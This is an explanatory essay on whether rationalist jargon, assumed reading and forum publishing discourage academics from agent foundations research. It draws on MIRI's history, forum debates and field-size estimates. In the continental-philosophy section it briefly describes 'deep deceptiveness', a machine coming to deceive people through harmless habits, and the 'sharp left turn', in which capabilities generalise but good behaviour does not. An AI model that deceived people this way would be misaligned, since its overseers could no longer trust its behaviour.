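# Do rationalist jargon and the Sequences keep academics out of agent foundations research?

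## Agent foundations, LessWrong and the three suspected barriers

Agent foundations is mathematical and philosophical research on what agents are, how they reason and how they decide. An agent is anything that chooses actions for their results, such as a person, a company or a chess program. A small group around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, began the work as a way to make advanced AI safe. They thought nobody could vouch for how a machine would behave in new situations without a theory of what sort of thing it is. They published much of the work as posts on LessWrong, the forum of the rationalist community, the people and organisations that formed around Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing on reasoning. Researchers in the field have long worried that this way of writing may put off mathematicians, philosophers and computer scientists in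 universities.

One question in agent foundations is how a reasoner should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it has not yet proved. For example, before anybody calculates the digit of pi in position 10^100, one in ten looks like the right probability that it is a 7, but the standard rules of probability don't allow that answer. They require that if A logically implies B, then P(A) ≤ P(B). The axioms of arithmetic have probability 1 and imply every theorem, so every theorem must also have probability 1, and every refutable statement must have probability 0. Because the digit can be calculated, the claim that it is a 7 must already have probability 1 or 0. A reasoner that obeyed these rules would have to know all of provable mathematics before it started.

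No person or machine is like that, so real reasoners need other rules. Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI proposed a set in 2016. Roughly, a reasoner's probabilities should behave like prices that no fast betting strategy can exploit for unlimited profit at limited risk. Other questions in the field include how to choose when somebody else can predict the choice, and how a machine could trust a successor smarter than itself. Philosophers, economists and logicians have long worked on closely related questions, so the absence of academics, if there is one, needs explaining.

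### From MIRI to the Alignment Forum

By MIRI's own account, Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded it in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the organisation turned to what people now call alignment, the problem of getting such systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. From about 2006 to 2012 it put most of its effort into building communities, including the rationalist community. During those years Yudkowsky wrote the Sequences, several hundred essays on reasoning, and LessWrong opened in 2009. MIRI made agent foundations its main work only in 2013.

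The community, with its website and its habits of speech, came first, and the research programme developed within it. The early researchers wrote for insiders by default, because those were the readers they had.

The name "agent foundations" is a partial exception, because MIRI chose it partly to tell outsiders what the research was about. Some people, possibly including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, thought it was a better description of the kind of alignment research the group was doing. MIRI also wanted to distinguish the programme from its second agenda, from 2016, on machine learning. It had already used the name on a website in 2015, so the wish for a better description presumably came first.

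That website was the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum. MIRI announced it on 18 March 2015, in *Introducing the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum*, as a place for technical discussion of the institute's research problems. Many of its first users came from a closed email group on decision theory or had written relevant posts on LessWrong, according to the forum's *Welcome, New Contributors*. According to the announcement on LessWrong, *New forum for MIRI research*, a reason for the separate site was that academics whom people had sent to LessWrong wondered why the decision theory posts shared a site with talk of polyamory, cryonics and Harry Potter.

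This is one insider's recollection, without a count of how many academics reacted this way or a record of what they did next. Still, people at MIRI took the problem seriously enough to help build a separate website. The academics found it strange that the technical posts appeared alongside posts on other subjects, and the new forum addressed this by letting moderators close discussions of human rationality, effective altruism or "non-technical philosophizing". The forum kept the technical vocabulary and the practice of publishing in posts.

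The forum lasted about three years. In July 2018 the LessWrong team opened a test version of a replacement. *Announcing AlignmentForum.org Beta* says the old site was awkward to maintain, made it harder to bring in new researchers, and served only one approach to alignment while others were growing. The Alignment Forum launched fully on 29 October 2018. In *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum*, Habryka (2018) described making it easier for new people to start research as a core goal of the design. Members post directly, and everything they post also appears on LessWrong, where anyone can comment. Members can also promote good LessWrong contributions to the Alignment Forum. The new design partly reversed the 2015 arrangement by moving the open part of the discussion back to the general site.

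According to the AI Alignment Forum's 2021 *Welcome & FAQ!*, only 50 to 100 people could post without review, and working professionally on alignment was not enough to qualify. Anyone else could submit a post and expect a decision within three days. The page says a forum has advantages over journals and conferences because publication is immediate, readers rate quality by voting, and links make work easy to share. It also reports a survey of 34 early users, who rated how often they wanted to see various kinds of post on a scale from 1 to 5. New theoretical research of the sort MIRI did scored 4.4, the highest of any category, while clearer explanations of ideas already discussed scored 3.7. The sample is tiny and includes only people who already used the forum, but it suggests that its audience somewhat preferred new ideas to better explanations of existing ones.

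### How small the field is

MIRI's support for the research faded in stages. From 2017 it prioritised a more engineering-heavy programme. In 2021 and 2022 it kept the agent foundations team at the same size and did not try to expand it. In 2023 it turned to policy and public communication, having grown more pessimistic that technical work would bear fruit in time. According to MIRI's newsletter, the team left at the end of June 2024 to continue as independent researchers. Abram Demski (2024) wrote more bluntly in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that MIRI had eliminated the team and that Demski had been out of a job for a little over a month. Jargon played no part in these events. A field can shrink because its main employer loses hope in it, and any argument that the writing style explains the field's size has to address that alternative explanation.

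*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists three agent foundations groups still active: Dovetail Research, CORAL and Orthogonal. It estimates their staff at five, two and one full-time equivalents, for a total of eight out of 620 in technical AI safety, or a little over 1%. The estimate covers organisations, so it misses independent researchers, including the former MIRI team, and academics who work on the same questions under another name.

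The other count is of output. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, the third in a yearly series, gathers about 800 links. It lists ten items under agent foundations, four under "tiling agents" (systems that modify themselves and keep their goals) and six under the learning-theoretic agenda, a related programme led by Vanessa Kosoy. Together they make up about 2.5% of the total. For comparison, the review lists 18 items on unlearning, the attempt to make a trained model forget particular things. The *Theory* section of the review's website labels all of these items "papers", though the ten under agent foundations mix academic papers, such as one by Cole Wyeth and Marcus Hutter, with forum posts. Counting only journal and conference papers would give a lower figure.

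The prospects for agent foundations improved in 2026. In June, Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 461* that researchers from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team and from Timaeus, an alignment theory startup, had formed a nonprofit called Sequent. Two weeks after the launch, the founders renamed it Resolution because another startup was already called Sequent, according to *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform*. Resolution aims to have 40 to 80 staff within two years and lists agent foundations among its interests. It has a $160 million grant from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, of which $52 million depends on hiring and on how much computing power it needs. The grant is for the whole organisation, not just its work on agent foundations.

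The team has five members: Jeremy Gillen, Demski, Garrabrant, Sam Eisenstat and Kaarel Hänni. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Gillen describes their work as a continuation of MIRI's, with current projects on concepts, trust and legitimacy, and better foundations for game theory. They plan to recruit experienced researchers soon, and interns and juniors later. The question about language has some practical importance here because the existing groups have only a handful of people, so experienced recruits will have to come largely from elsewhere, most obviously universities. For a team of five, losing even one mathematician who is put off by the language would be noticeable.

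### Vocabulary, reading and form

People who complain about the writing tend to run together several things that have different cures.

Vocabulary is the most visible of the three suspected barriers. The complaint is about terms that people in the community invented or redefined, such as "logical uncertainty" or "updateless", and not about jargon in itself, which every specialism has. Gillen's announcement lists "Cartesian Frames", "Infra-Bayes" and "Reflective Oracles" among the team's intellectual predecessors without explaining them. Readers can at least tell that these terms are unfamiliar, but they may not notice when an ordinary word has a special meaning.

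Expected reading is a separate matter from jargon, because a text can use plain words and still depend on arguments made elsewhere. The community calls this gap inferential distance, meaning the number of steps of explanation between what a listener already accepts and the claim somebody is making. It depends on both the listener and the claim. A logician already knows the theorems about what a formal system can prove about itself, but may need four or five steps to see why anyone wants a machine that trusts its successor. The Sequences are the best-known candidate for required reading, but Gillen points newcomers to *Embedded Agency*, a 2018 series by Demski and Garrabrant, with MIRI's technical agenda papers as further background. The Alignment Forum's introductory list also begins with *Embedded Agency*. One commenter on that page, who started at the top of the list in late 2021, found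 the illustrated version a confusing introduction to alignment and came to appreciate it only later.

The forum post format is another suspected barrier. Authors publish on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum without journal referees, so no referee makes them define their terms or cite earlier philosophical work on the same idea. Discussion follows in public comments. A post may appear beside unrelated material, and a hiring committee would give its author little credit for it.

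The three suspected barriers can occur separately. An author can use textbook terms or coined ones in either a forum post or a journal article. A glossary would help with vocabulary, but not with a reader's doubts about why the problem matters. Moving everything into journals would change the form but could leave the other two barriers in place.

### What "barrier" could mean

"Barrier" is vague as well. It could mean that an academic never starts reading. For example, a philosopher might follow a link, see pseudonyms and vote counts, and leave. The site's appearance or reputation would then be what put them off, however good the exposition is. This kind of loss is also the hardest to measure, because people who never start reading don't comment.

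Another possibility is that the academic starts reading and gives up. Unexplained terms and missing background are the obvious possible causes, and a better introduction might fix the problem. The commenter who began with *Embedded Agency* nearly gave up but kept going, and people who give up tend not to appear in comment threads.

An academic could also read to the end but misunderstand, taking a familiar word in its usual sense when the writer means something else. They might then decide the claim is obvious or false and tell colleagues so. This may be worse than giving up, because both the academic and the writer could miss the mistake.

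Finally, an academic might understand the work but gain nothing professionally by joining in. A result that appears only as an online post may count for little towards a permanent job, and colleagues may not recognise the topic. Translating the vocabulary wouldn't help this person, but a salary might. Resolution promises pay well above academic norms. One of its founders, Daniel Murfet, had earlier left a tenured position in pure mathematics for alignment research at Timaeus, where he went to apply singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of how models learn. That is a different programme from agent foundations, so his case shows only that a mathematician will sometimes leave academia for alignment research.

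Some people stay away because they disagree with the research strategy, which is not one of the three suspected barriers. When the 2015 forum opened, one commenter on LessWrong read the draft rules, which put recent advances in AI and machine learning off topic, called the project an ivory tower and declined to take part. A long argument followed about whether a theory of reasoners with unlimited computing power is much help in understanding machines that people could build. Clearer prose would only have sharpened that disagreement. Any estimate of how many academics the language keeps out has to exclude those who understood the programme and thought it a bad bet.

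Opinion divides into three positions. The first is that the vocabulary, the assumed reading and the forum format keep out capable academics who would otherwise contribute. The second is that a shared language and quick informal posts allowed a few people to do precise work on questions that had no settled terms, and that this was worth losing some readers. The third is that language is a minor obstacle, and that academics stay away mainly because they doubt the problems are worth studying or have no career incentive to work on them.

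## The case that the writing keeps academics out

Many academics distrusted the people who worried about AI alignment before reading any of their posts. David Krueger, a professor of AI at the University of Montreal, says in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that most academics dismissed the community as "very fringe" until quite recently. Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI models at Harvard, compares this distrust to people's suspicion of religious recruiters. On the view that the writing keeps academics out, terms found in no textbook and arguments that depend on other posts then confirm the distrust.

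One LessWrong commenter showed posts from the site to people in machine learning. Some had never heard of the author and assumed there was a reason for that. Others found too little code or mathematics to judge the work by. The commenter summed up their reaction as "I can't even say it is wrong". These readers would have had to turn the post into a checkable claim themselves, and they saw no reason to do that for a stranger. Another commenter, who had moved from academia into mainstream machine learning, had found academic papers frustrating as a student but often found research on LessWrong even harder to understand. Both reports concern alignment posts in general, so they are only indirect evidence about agent foundations.

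Some academics react badly to the claims rather than the writing. Krueger has written that some established academics place LessWrong's users at the peak of "mount stupid", the point on a joke graph where people know very little and feel very sure. According to Transformer, they were reacting to unsupported claims, such as that AIs will be "rational agents". Plainer writing wouldn't have helped without arguments for those claims.

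### Krueger on legibility and competition

In March 2023 Krueger, then an assistant professor at Cambridge, posted *Publish or Perish* on LessWrong, a short reconstruction of several conversations with safety researchers outside universities and the big AI companies. He urges them to write up their work properly and submit it to machine learning venues. They answer that they already work with everybody they want to talk to. He asks about the people they don't know, who might have expertise the group lacks. They then say they lack the skill and time, and he concludes that funders should make funding conditional on "legible outputs".

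A text is legible in this sense if an expert who doesn't know the authors can find its claims, see what supports them and compare them with earlier work. A legible text can still be difficult, and a proof in standard notation may be legible to only a few hundred people.

The question about unknown people is the best part of the argument, because a group content with its current contacts can't easily tell who it is missing. Hans Waschke-Wischedag (2023) wrote more bluntly in *Why you should publish your research in academic fashion* that people who publish only on a few chosen websites are "actively excluding most researchers" from noticing their work.

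The funding proposal is weaker. One commenter objected that thousands of people already have to produce legible work to get paid, and asked what a dozen more would add. Someone in the thread replied that nobody pays those thousands to work on the right problems. That is a fair answer, but the case then depends on these being the right problems, which many academics doubt.

Krueger was thinking mainly of machine learning, and much agent foundations work would look out of place at a machine learning conference. A comment in the same thread extends the advice to any academic field where the work could fit, which for agent foundations would mostly mean logic, theoretical computer science, economics and philosophy. But part of Krueger's case was that machine learning researchers were becoming interested in safety because their systems were improving so fast, and logicians have less reason to seek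 out safety work.

Krueger ends with a suggestion he calls cynical, that not publishing is a good way to build a "moat" around one's research. Anyone who wants to work on the topic has to talk to the people already doing it, who can decide whom to help. Those people also needn't worry that someone more experienced will show that their work is mistaken, or do it better. When commenters protested, Krueger said he wasn't accusing anyone of bad motives. He meant that informal work shields its authors from competition, and that more competition would push them to write more clearly. If so, the situation sustains itself, because unclear writing keeps away the rivals who would give them a reason to write clearly.

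One commenter replied that outsiders don't need to talk to anybody, because the posts are free to read on the Alignment Forum, while many journals charge for access. This answers only part of the complaint, since free access doesn't help someone who can't follow the posts. A better objection was that a rival could write up the idea in an informal post as a paper and take the credit.

The most persuasive reply was that the researchers avoid writing papers for the reason they give, which is that it takes too much time away from research to be worth it. They may be right, or they may overestimate the time because the work is boring and frustrating. Neither possibility implies a hidden wish to avoid rivals. The commenter who defended this explanation still agreed with Krueger that more people on LessWrong should make their work publishable, so the dispute about motives doesn't affect that advice.

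Avoiding the labour of rewriting is the likelier motive, and nobody in the thread offered evidence that researchers wanted protection. A free rewriting service could test this, because researchers who mind only the labour should welcome it, while those who value the protection would have a reason to refuse. One commenter wondered whether somebody could make a job of converting the best forum posts into papers. Another had helped adapt two pieces of the community's work as preprints, including one on Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it. Both pieces needed heavy rewriting and expansion, and the commenter thought the effort clearly worthwhile.

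The writing can keep academics out even if nobody in the field is trying to avoid competition. Alex Altair, who has vetted applicants for the agent foundations group Dovetail, told Transformer that choosing somebody he already knows is much easier than vetting "a random person from the internet". Busy people ordinarily hire this way, and nothing suggests that he fears competition. An outside mathematician still starts at a disadvantage, and clearer posts would remove only some of it because the mathematician would still be a stranger.

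An author puts in all the time and effort of writing a paper, but most of the benefit goes to other people. One commenter also argued that authors who consider only their own interests will therefore publish less than would be best for the field. The reply was that academics often publish too much, because papers bring them jobs and grants. Both can be true, since an independent researcher with a private grant may gain little from a paper that would help a university lecturer get promoted.

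Nicholas Kross made a broader appeal to alignment researchers to write clearly in *No you need to write clearer* (2023). That October, Kross added a note admitting that the post hadn't considered how people should share half-formed or fragile ideas. This is a gap in the case for clarity, since researchers often post an idea in the hope that somebody will help them state it clearly.

### The comparison with continental philosophy

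Krueger's complaint is about whether outsiders can find and check the work. In *Agent Foundations Reminds Me of Continental Philosophy* (2026), the LessWrong user IanWS criticized how the arguments are put together. IanWS had spent a lot of time on French thought in college, had started researching alignment within the previous year, and sometimes had the uncanny feeling of being back in class.

"Continental philosophy" loosely names several traditions that developed mainly in France and Germany. Philosophers usually contrast it with analytic philosophy, which dominates English-speaking universities and emphasizes explicit definitions and arguments. In the essay, IanWS mainly criticizes one continental author, the psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan, who presented his theory of the self using special symbols, graphs and equations. IanWS thinks the notation made the theory look rigorous although it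 had little connection to evidence. Readers could enjoy working the theory out like a puzzle, and using its vocabulary made them sound clever.

IanWS sees a milder form of this in agent foundations. One example is functional decision theory, under which an agent should choose as if it were determining the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure runs. Another is "deep deceptiveness", the idea that a machine might come to deceive people through a combination of individually harmless habits. According to the essay, reading about these topics feels like learning something, but the reader struggles to work out the assumptions behind any single conclusion, and the argument often moves through a series of metaphors whose connection to real systems is unclear.

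The essay blames this partly on Yudkowsky's long, metaphorical style, which later writers have copied and which suits an introduction better than a defence of particular claims. It also blames the site for mixing speculative sketches with finished research. Many authors begin a post with an "epistemic status", a line about how confident they are. IanWS thinks that in practice this lets them say whatever they like.

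The essay's most detailed example is a series by Andrew Critch on "boundaries". Critch begins with everyday cases, such as an employee who keeps work separate from private life, and later offers a formal definition based on Markov blankets. A Markov blanket is a set of variables B that separates the inside of a system, I, from its environment, E. Once somebody knows B, learning E tells them nothing more about I:

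P(I | B, E) = P(I | B)

Critch uses an approximate version of this that can change over time. IanWS liked the series but worried that it turned a metaphor into mathematics and made a vague idea seem more precise than it was.

This example is weak evidence that the writing shuts academics out. Markov blankets are a standard tool, and IanWS notes that active inference, a theory from neuroscience, uses them for a similar purpose. A statistician might find the formal part of Critch's series the easiest to read. One commenter also noticed that this complaint is nearly the reverse of the complaint about metaphor, and suggested that analytic philosophy would be a better comparison if the problem is formalism disconnected from reality.

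The other main example, the "sharp left turn", is more damaging. This is Nate Soares's name for a moment when an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new tasks but its good behaviour doesn't. IanWS says that some arguments about AI risk depend on this idea although Soares and others specify it poorly, and quotes Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, in support. Christiano knew the vocabulary and the background well, so if he found the idea underspecified, neither a glossary nor the Sequences would make it clear to an outsider. But the sharp left turn is a prediction about how AI will develop, and it would be unfair to judge the more mathematical parts of agent foundations by it.

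Another commenter disputed that researchers write like Yudkowsky, and pointed out that even Yudkowsky often doesn't. His technical articles on Arbital, a site for explaining difficult subjects, are concise and contain no stories. The commenter also listed Christiano, Vanessa Kosoy, John Wentworth and several others as counterexamples, along with the work on logical induction, Garrabrant and colleagues' theory of prices and betting strategies. The commenter added that the Sequences are not really alignment research. IanWS conceded that the essay's examples could be better but still thought the Sequences had led others to write in a verbose style where it didn't belong. The commenter asked for an example of research in that style. Neither Critch's definition nor a vaguely specified prediction is a good example of it.

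The commenter is right about style, at least in the examples offered. The leading writers in agent foundations don't generally argue by parable, and the essay doesn't show that they do. The list is weaker evidence that academics can read them, because a text can be concise and exact but nearly impossible for an outsider to follow. Infra-Bayesianism, Kosoy's theory of reasoning when no single probability distribution describes the uncertainty, is an example. Another person in the thread, who had given a university talk in Tokyo about agent foundations, wrote of the appeal of becoming "one of the few people in the world who understands" its mathematics. This person liked abstract mathematics and knew the field well enough to give a tour of it, but still hadn't learned the theory. The list also includes only well-known researchers, while a newcomer who follows links will read many posts by other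 people.

The complaint about unstated assumptions is stronger than the complaint about style. In the comments, IanWS said the essay was meant to get authors to state their assumptions, ideally as axioms, so that readers could judge whether a theory was defensible. It was not meant as a critique of agent foundations as such. Analytic philosophers don't state everything either, but IanWS said a reader can usually identify the tradition an author works in and look up its common arguments in places such as the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*. A commenter replied, correctly, that plenty of analytic philosophy starts from thought experiments and theories without axioms. But the encyclopedia still lets an outsider look up a philosophy paper's unstated assumptions, while in agent foundations they will often have to find the right old post or ask somebody.

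IanWS was still doing alignment research. The essay is good evidence that an educated and willing reader can find the work frustrating, but it doesn't show how many readers give up.

### Phrases the editors didn't notice

An exchange in 2026 suggests that authors often can't tell which parts of their writing outsiders will find strange, though advice to write for outsiders assumes they can. Jess Riedel, a physicist at NTT Research, and Dan MacKinlay had announced a peer-reviewed journal for theoretical alignment research in *An Alignment Journal* (2026). Its advisers included established academics such as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, and the editors wanted more academics to take part.

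In the comments on the LessWrong copy, a reader asked whether the editors had meant to address that community instead of the wider group of researchers who might publish in the journal. An editor replied that they were trying to reach both and asked where the tone might exclude scientists from other fields. The reader listed eight phrases, including "The Core Bet", "friction that kills speed", "counterfactually positive impact" and "credibly status-accruing". Riedel answered that the editors had been writing the way they tend to talk more than aiming at LessWrong, and promised more conventional wording in future.

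None of the eight phrases is a technical term from agent foundations. "Bet" and "build-in-the-open" sound like startup language. "Counterfactually positive impact" comes from effective altruism and means good that wouldn't have happened otherwise. "This project could fail" contains no unusual words, and presumably struck the reader because academic announcements seldom say such a thing. A glossary wouldn't cover most of this. The reader's broader point was that the post assumed a worldview that other academics might not share, so they might feel it wasn't meant for them.

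All but one of the phrases also appear in the version on the journal's own blog, so academics who never visited LessWrong could have come across them. The next post, *An alignment journal features and policies* (2026), is plainer. One of its stated goals is to make the best alignment research legible to outsiders, including researchers in neighbouring fields. But its summary includes "benchmaxxing", slang for tuning a model to score well on standard tests. A machine learning researcher would probably know the word, but a philosopher might not.

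This was one reader's impression of how academics might feel, and no academic in the thread said the wording had put them off. Still, these editors were trying to attract academics, and one of them worked as a physicist, yet they had to ask what the problem was. Researchers writing for friends have even less reason to notice their own writing habits. The wording can also be unclear to readers who know the forum well. In 2021 Krueger asked on LessWrong whether "gears-level", which is commonly used there to describe an explanation in terms of working parts, was just a synonym for "mechanistic".

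### The argument in steps

The case that the writing keeps academics out combines several claims, and somebody could accept some of them and reject others.

1. Some academics outside the community could make valuable contributions to agent foundations. (Empirical.)
2. Enough of them come across the work, or would do so if its authors published where they look. (Empirical.)
3. The vocabulary, the assumed reading or the forum format causes many of them to ignore the work, give up on it or misunderstand it. (Empirical.)
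4. If researchers wrote and published differently, a useful number of these academics would contribute. (Empirical.)
5. Their contributions would be worth more than the research time that the change would cost. (Partly empirical and partly a judgement about what matters.)
6. Authors won't change enough unprompted, because they don't notice the problem, bear costs that mostly benefit others, or face too little competition. (Empirical.)
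7. Therefore researchers should write for academics, and funders should encourage them to. (A recommendation, which follows if the other steps hold.)

The complaints from Krueger, IanWS and the machine learning researchers are mostly evidence that the writing gives readers trouble. They are much weaker evidence that better writing would bring in contributors, since some of the same readers may also think the research problems are misconceived.

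The recent growth of AI safety in universities also complicates the causal claim. Saphra told Transformer that safety is now a very hot topic in academia, which has no shortage of students. Applications to MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, rose about twentyfold in three years. Academics and students can evidently get past the field's odd reputation when the subject seems important and the work is available. But most of this interest is in research on existing AI models, so it doesn't show that a logician would put up with the vocabulary of agent foundations.

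The effort of changing matters more in a small field. One of Krueger's critics guessed that, for some projects, getting results into a machine learning conference would at least halve the amount of research and discussion with colleagues. If it halved research at the three agent foundations organisations with a combined staff of about eight, they would need eight more people, working at the same reduced rate, to do as much research as before. If papers took only a fifth of their time, two more people would be enough. Posting preprints without conference review would take even less time. This calculation leaves out the expertise that the group lacks, which Krueger wanted most from outsiders. A logician who found a serious mistake early could save the eight of them years of work.

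## The case that a shared language made fast, exact work possible

Defenders of the vocabulary often start from how hard it is to explain an unfamiliar idea briefly. *Expecting Short Inferential Distances*, an October 2007 essay in Yudkowsky's Sequences, describes the problem. Yudkowsky writes that people evolved in bands of at most 200, with no writing, where everybody had the same background knowledge. Somebody who found a new oasis had to explain where it was, but not what an oasis is. If somebody said something with no obvious support, the others could safely assume they were a liar or an idiot. He thinks people still talk and listen as if they lived in those bands, so speakers go back one step in their explanations when they need to go back two or more, and listeners conclude that the speaker has no good reasons.

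His example is a biologist defending evolution. When the biologist says that evolution is the simplest explanation, a physicist who knows the history of science from Newton to Einstein sees why that counts for so much. Someone without that history finds the point interesting but not decisive, and thinks the biologist is arrogant. The biologist decides that this listener is an idiot, but the listener lacks a lesson about explanations in general that the physicist learned years earlier.

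Yudkowsky concludes that a clear argument has to start from what the audience already accepts. Krueger could cite this as a reason to explain more, so the defence of jargon has to add that if a claim rests on ten ideas most people lack, nobody can teach all ten in one conversation. A group that wants to discuss the claim has to teach the ideas beforehand and give them names. The Sequences did much of that teaching. Duncan Sabien, in *Sapir-Whorf for Rationalists* (2023), describes them as a tool for fixing some 50 to 500 new concepts in the reader's vocabulary.

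The evolutionary story is speculative, but the argument doesn't depend on it. A bigger worry is that people can use inferential distance to excuse a bad argument. One LessWrong user took the essay to mean that when an expert's argument seems to have gaps, inferential distance is a much more likely cause than a real flaw. This is sensible advice about evolution, because textbooks contain the missing steps, but in a young field with few textbooks, those steps may not exist.

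### One term in place of a paragraph

A post by Kosoy on infra-Bayesianism, which the LessWrong team quotes in *JargonBot Beta Test* (2024), shows how one term can replace a longer description. Kosoy observes that infra-Bayesianism and AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power, both assume the "cartesian cybernetic framework". The term covers two assumptions, that the universe divides sharply into an agent and an environment, and that the two affect each other only through the agent's actions and the observations it receives.

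In the simplest mathematical version, h is the history of all actions and observations so far. The agent is a rule π that gives the probability of each next action a, and the environment is a rule μ that gives the probability of each next observation o:

π(a | h) and μ(o | h, a)

Nothing else passes between the agent and the environment. Because μ depends only on what the agent has done and seen, the environment can't read the agent's source code, overheat its processor or run a copy of the agent to predict its choices, though all of these can happen to a real machine.

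Suppose a researcher shows a colleague a proof that a certain learning agent does well in the long run. The colleague asks whether the result holds outside the Cartesian framework. Because they both know the term, the colleague doesn't have to state the framework's two assumptions, give examples of how they fail, or check that the researcher has the same failures in mind. They can go straight to the step where the proof fails.

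The example also shows that an author can use a special term to save words without shutting anybody out. Kosoy's post defines the term in the sentence that introduces it, and a computer scientist who has studied reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, would recognise the setup. Terms defined in another post, or across several, are harder for outsiders to follow.

A term's value depends on how often someone will use it. A term that takes ten minutes to learn and saves half a minute per use makes up the learning time after twenty uses. The five members of Resolution's team might use it that often in a week, but a logician who reads a single post never will. In *Against jargon* (2017), the philosopher Amanda Askell defines "jargon" as a new term whose drawbacks outweigh its benefits in a given context. "Equitable relief" may be a useful phrase between lawyers but jargon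 when a politician says it to constituents.

### Byrnes, Manheim and the cost of telling outsiders

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who draws on neuroscience, gave the fullest reply to Krueger in the comments on *Publish or perish*. He divided a researcher's effort into figuring things out, telling other people who worry about extinction from AI, and telling the machine learning community. He agreed that the last deserves some effort but suspected that the field already did slightly too much of it. He guessed that, for some projects, writing conference papers would at least halve the first two kinds of work. He thought the loss could be much larger where the wish to publish changed what people chose to study.

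Byrnes compared alignment with climate modelling. He wanted climate modellers to spend most of their time improving their models with other modellers, in their own jargon. Some would write popular books anyway, and some outsiders with a stake in the results would learn the jargon. He argued that it would be very bad if work that is hard to explain stopped because the people doing it were busy explaining. He expected alignment ideas to reach machine learning in the same way, through academics such as Krueger who belong to both worlds.

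The comparison supports the value of specialised language. But climate modellers learn their terms from courses and textbooks, rival groups build competing models, and measurements of the real climate eventually test them all. A modeller who uses a word loosely has plenty of colleagues who will notice. Agent foundations has a handful of people and very little data. A defender could fairly answer that every specialism was once small, and that people had to invent the terms before anyone could put them in a textbook. There is less reason here to hope that academics will spread the ideas more widely, because the academics Byrnes had in mind worked in computer science departments and seldom spoke to logicians or philosophers.

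Byrnes defended jargon, but not for every audience, and he put a lot of work into explaining his ideas to outsiders. In two years of full-time alignment work he had published no peer-reviewed papers on it, but he had written many posts for neuroscientists, using their background assumptions and no jargon from elsewhere. He also emailed them questions and asked for comments on drafts about their work. Authors sometimes told him that he might be the first person, apart from collaborators and referees, to read their paper closely. He was confident that far more neuroscientists knew his ideas than if he had spent the same time on journal articles, though this is his own impression, without a count. His case is useful because he wrote posts instead of papers but kept the academics' vocabulary.

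David Manheim, the commenter who had worked on the Goodhart's law preprint, replied that Byrnes was unusually proactive and that most people in the community would be better off if they engaged with outsiders as Byrnes did. He added that early-career researchers without a PhD would struggle to get a hearing without published work.

Manheim mainly answered that insiders put too little effort into writing for each other and produce "sub-par forum posts". A clearer post, he thought, would serve their colleagues and also make an academic version much easier to write. On this view, part of the extra work that Byrnes blamed on conferences comes from having written the first version badly. Manheim also warned that people easily mistake their work for progress when reviewers would quickly show that it repeats something they hadn't read or isn't well thought through.

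Manheim is convincing about finished results, but less so about an idea that its author may abandon next week, since careful exposition of it would be wasted. In practice, he and Byrnes were not very far apart. Byrnes thought that posting a preprint without peer review was sometimes a great choice, and Manheim recommended starting that way. A former neuroscientist in the same thread was much more hostile to journals and called it an "insane slowdown" to wait for peer review when comments could serve the same purpose.

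### Essays for and against naming things

Byrnes took it for granted that jargon helps specialists. Others in the community have tried to explain why. Sabien argues in an essay that new distinctions lead people to coin new words, and that learning the words helps others see the distinctions. He imagines three people who each discover one concept and teach it to the other two. Each ends up with three concepts for the effort of about one and a half discoveries, so learning a concept takes about a quarter of the effort of discovering it. At the same rate, each member of a team of five could have five concepts for the effort of two discoveries.

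The rate is made up, and an outsider's would be worse. Sabien says that hearing a definition is often not enough, and that people may need awkward practice before they can see what a word refers to. He also considers the objection that new terms use up limited mental space. He replies that a word takes up almost none if it matches a distinction the reader already makes, and feels like a burden only if the reader has no use for it.

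This is the best argument that critics overestimate the harm to outsiders, whom they mostly have to imagine. An economist who has spent years on commitment problems might pick up "updateless" in an afternoon. The term roughly means acting on the plan one would have chosen before learning anything. But the same point explains why insiders may underestimate the harm. Sabien describes how each side judges by its own case. People who find the wording natural sincerely say it's no trouble, and the others can't believe them.

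Soares defended the community's phrasing in a 2021 Twitter thread that Sabien reprints. He prefers "my model of Alice wants chocolate" to "I think Alice wants chocolate" because Alice can reply that the model is wrong instead of saying "you are wrong". He suspects that he would gradually stop noticing such distinctions if he had to talk in words that don't express them. He also admits that jargon can turn into a tribal signal, and that bystanders may copy the phrase without the thinking behind it. If they do, two people's use of the same sentence is no longer evidence that they mean the same thing.

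*The possible shared Craft of deliberate Lexicogenesis* (2023), by an alignment researcher who writes as TsviBT, goes further and proposes that people work together on getting better at making words. It argues that ideas nobody can put into words tend to get lost, so the surviving ideas make it look as though every useful idea already has a word. This is a reasonable warning against assuming that ordinary or academic English must already be enough. The essay also says that before coining a word, people should ask whether they have something new to say with it, whether a word already exists, and whether a short phrase would do.

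Askell accepts that a compact term lets people build on an idea without writing baffling sentences. But she thinks that naming a concept makes it seem concrete and commonly understood even when it is vague, so people talk past one another. A new word can also give someone credit for an ordinary idea. If somebody labels arguing while upset "glopping", advice about it that anybody could have given starts to sound like that person's discovery. People therefore have reasons other than clarity to coin words, including the pleasure of it and the status of belonging.

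Her remedy is to choose names close to plain descriptions, so that people who don't know the exact meaning still get roughly the right idea. Another writer on LessWrong recommends nearly the opposite, because newcomers can at least see from an opaque name that they have something to learn. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman called fast, automatic thinking "System 1" and slow, deliberate thinking "System 2". Had he called them "emotional" and "rational", people who had never read him would have thought they already understood.

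Both are right about different readers. Academics are more likely to give up when a name is opaque and to misunderstand when it is familiar. For technical work, misunderstanding may be the worse danger, and it affects insiders too. *Danger of suggestive terminology* applies an old complaint about AI programmers to LessWrong. The complaint was that they called parts of their programs "understand" or "goal" and then credited the programs with what the words suggested. Familiar words such as "trust" and "agent" can mislead people in this way, but "infra-Bayesianism" can't.

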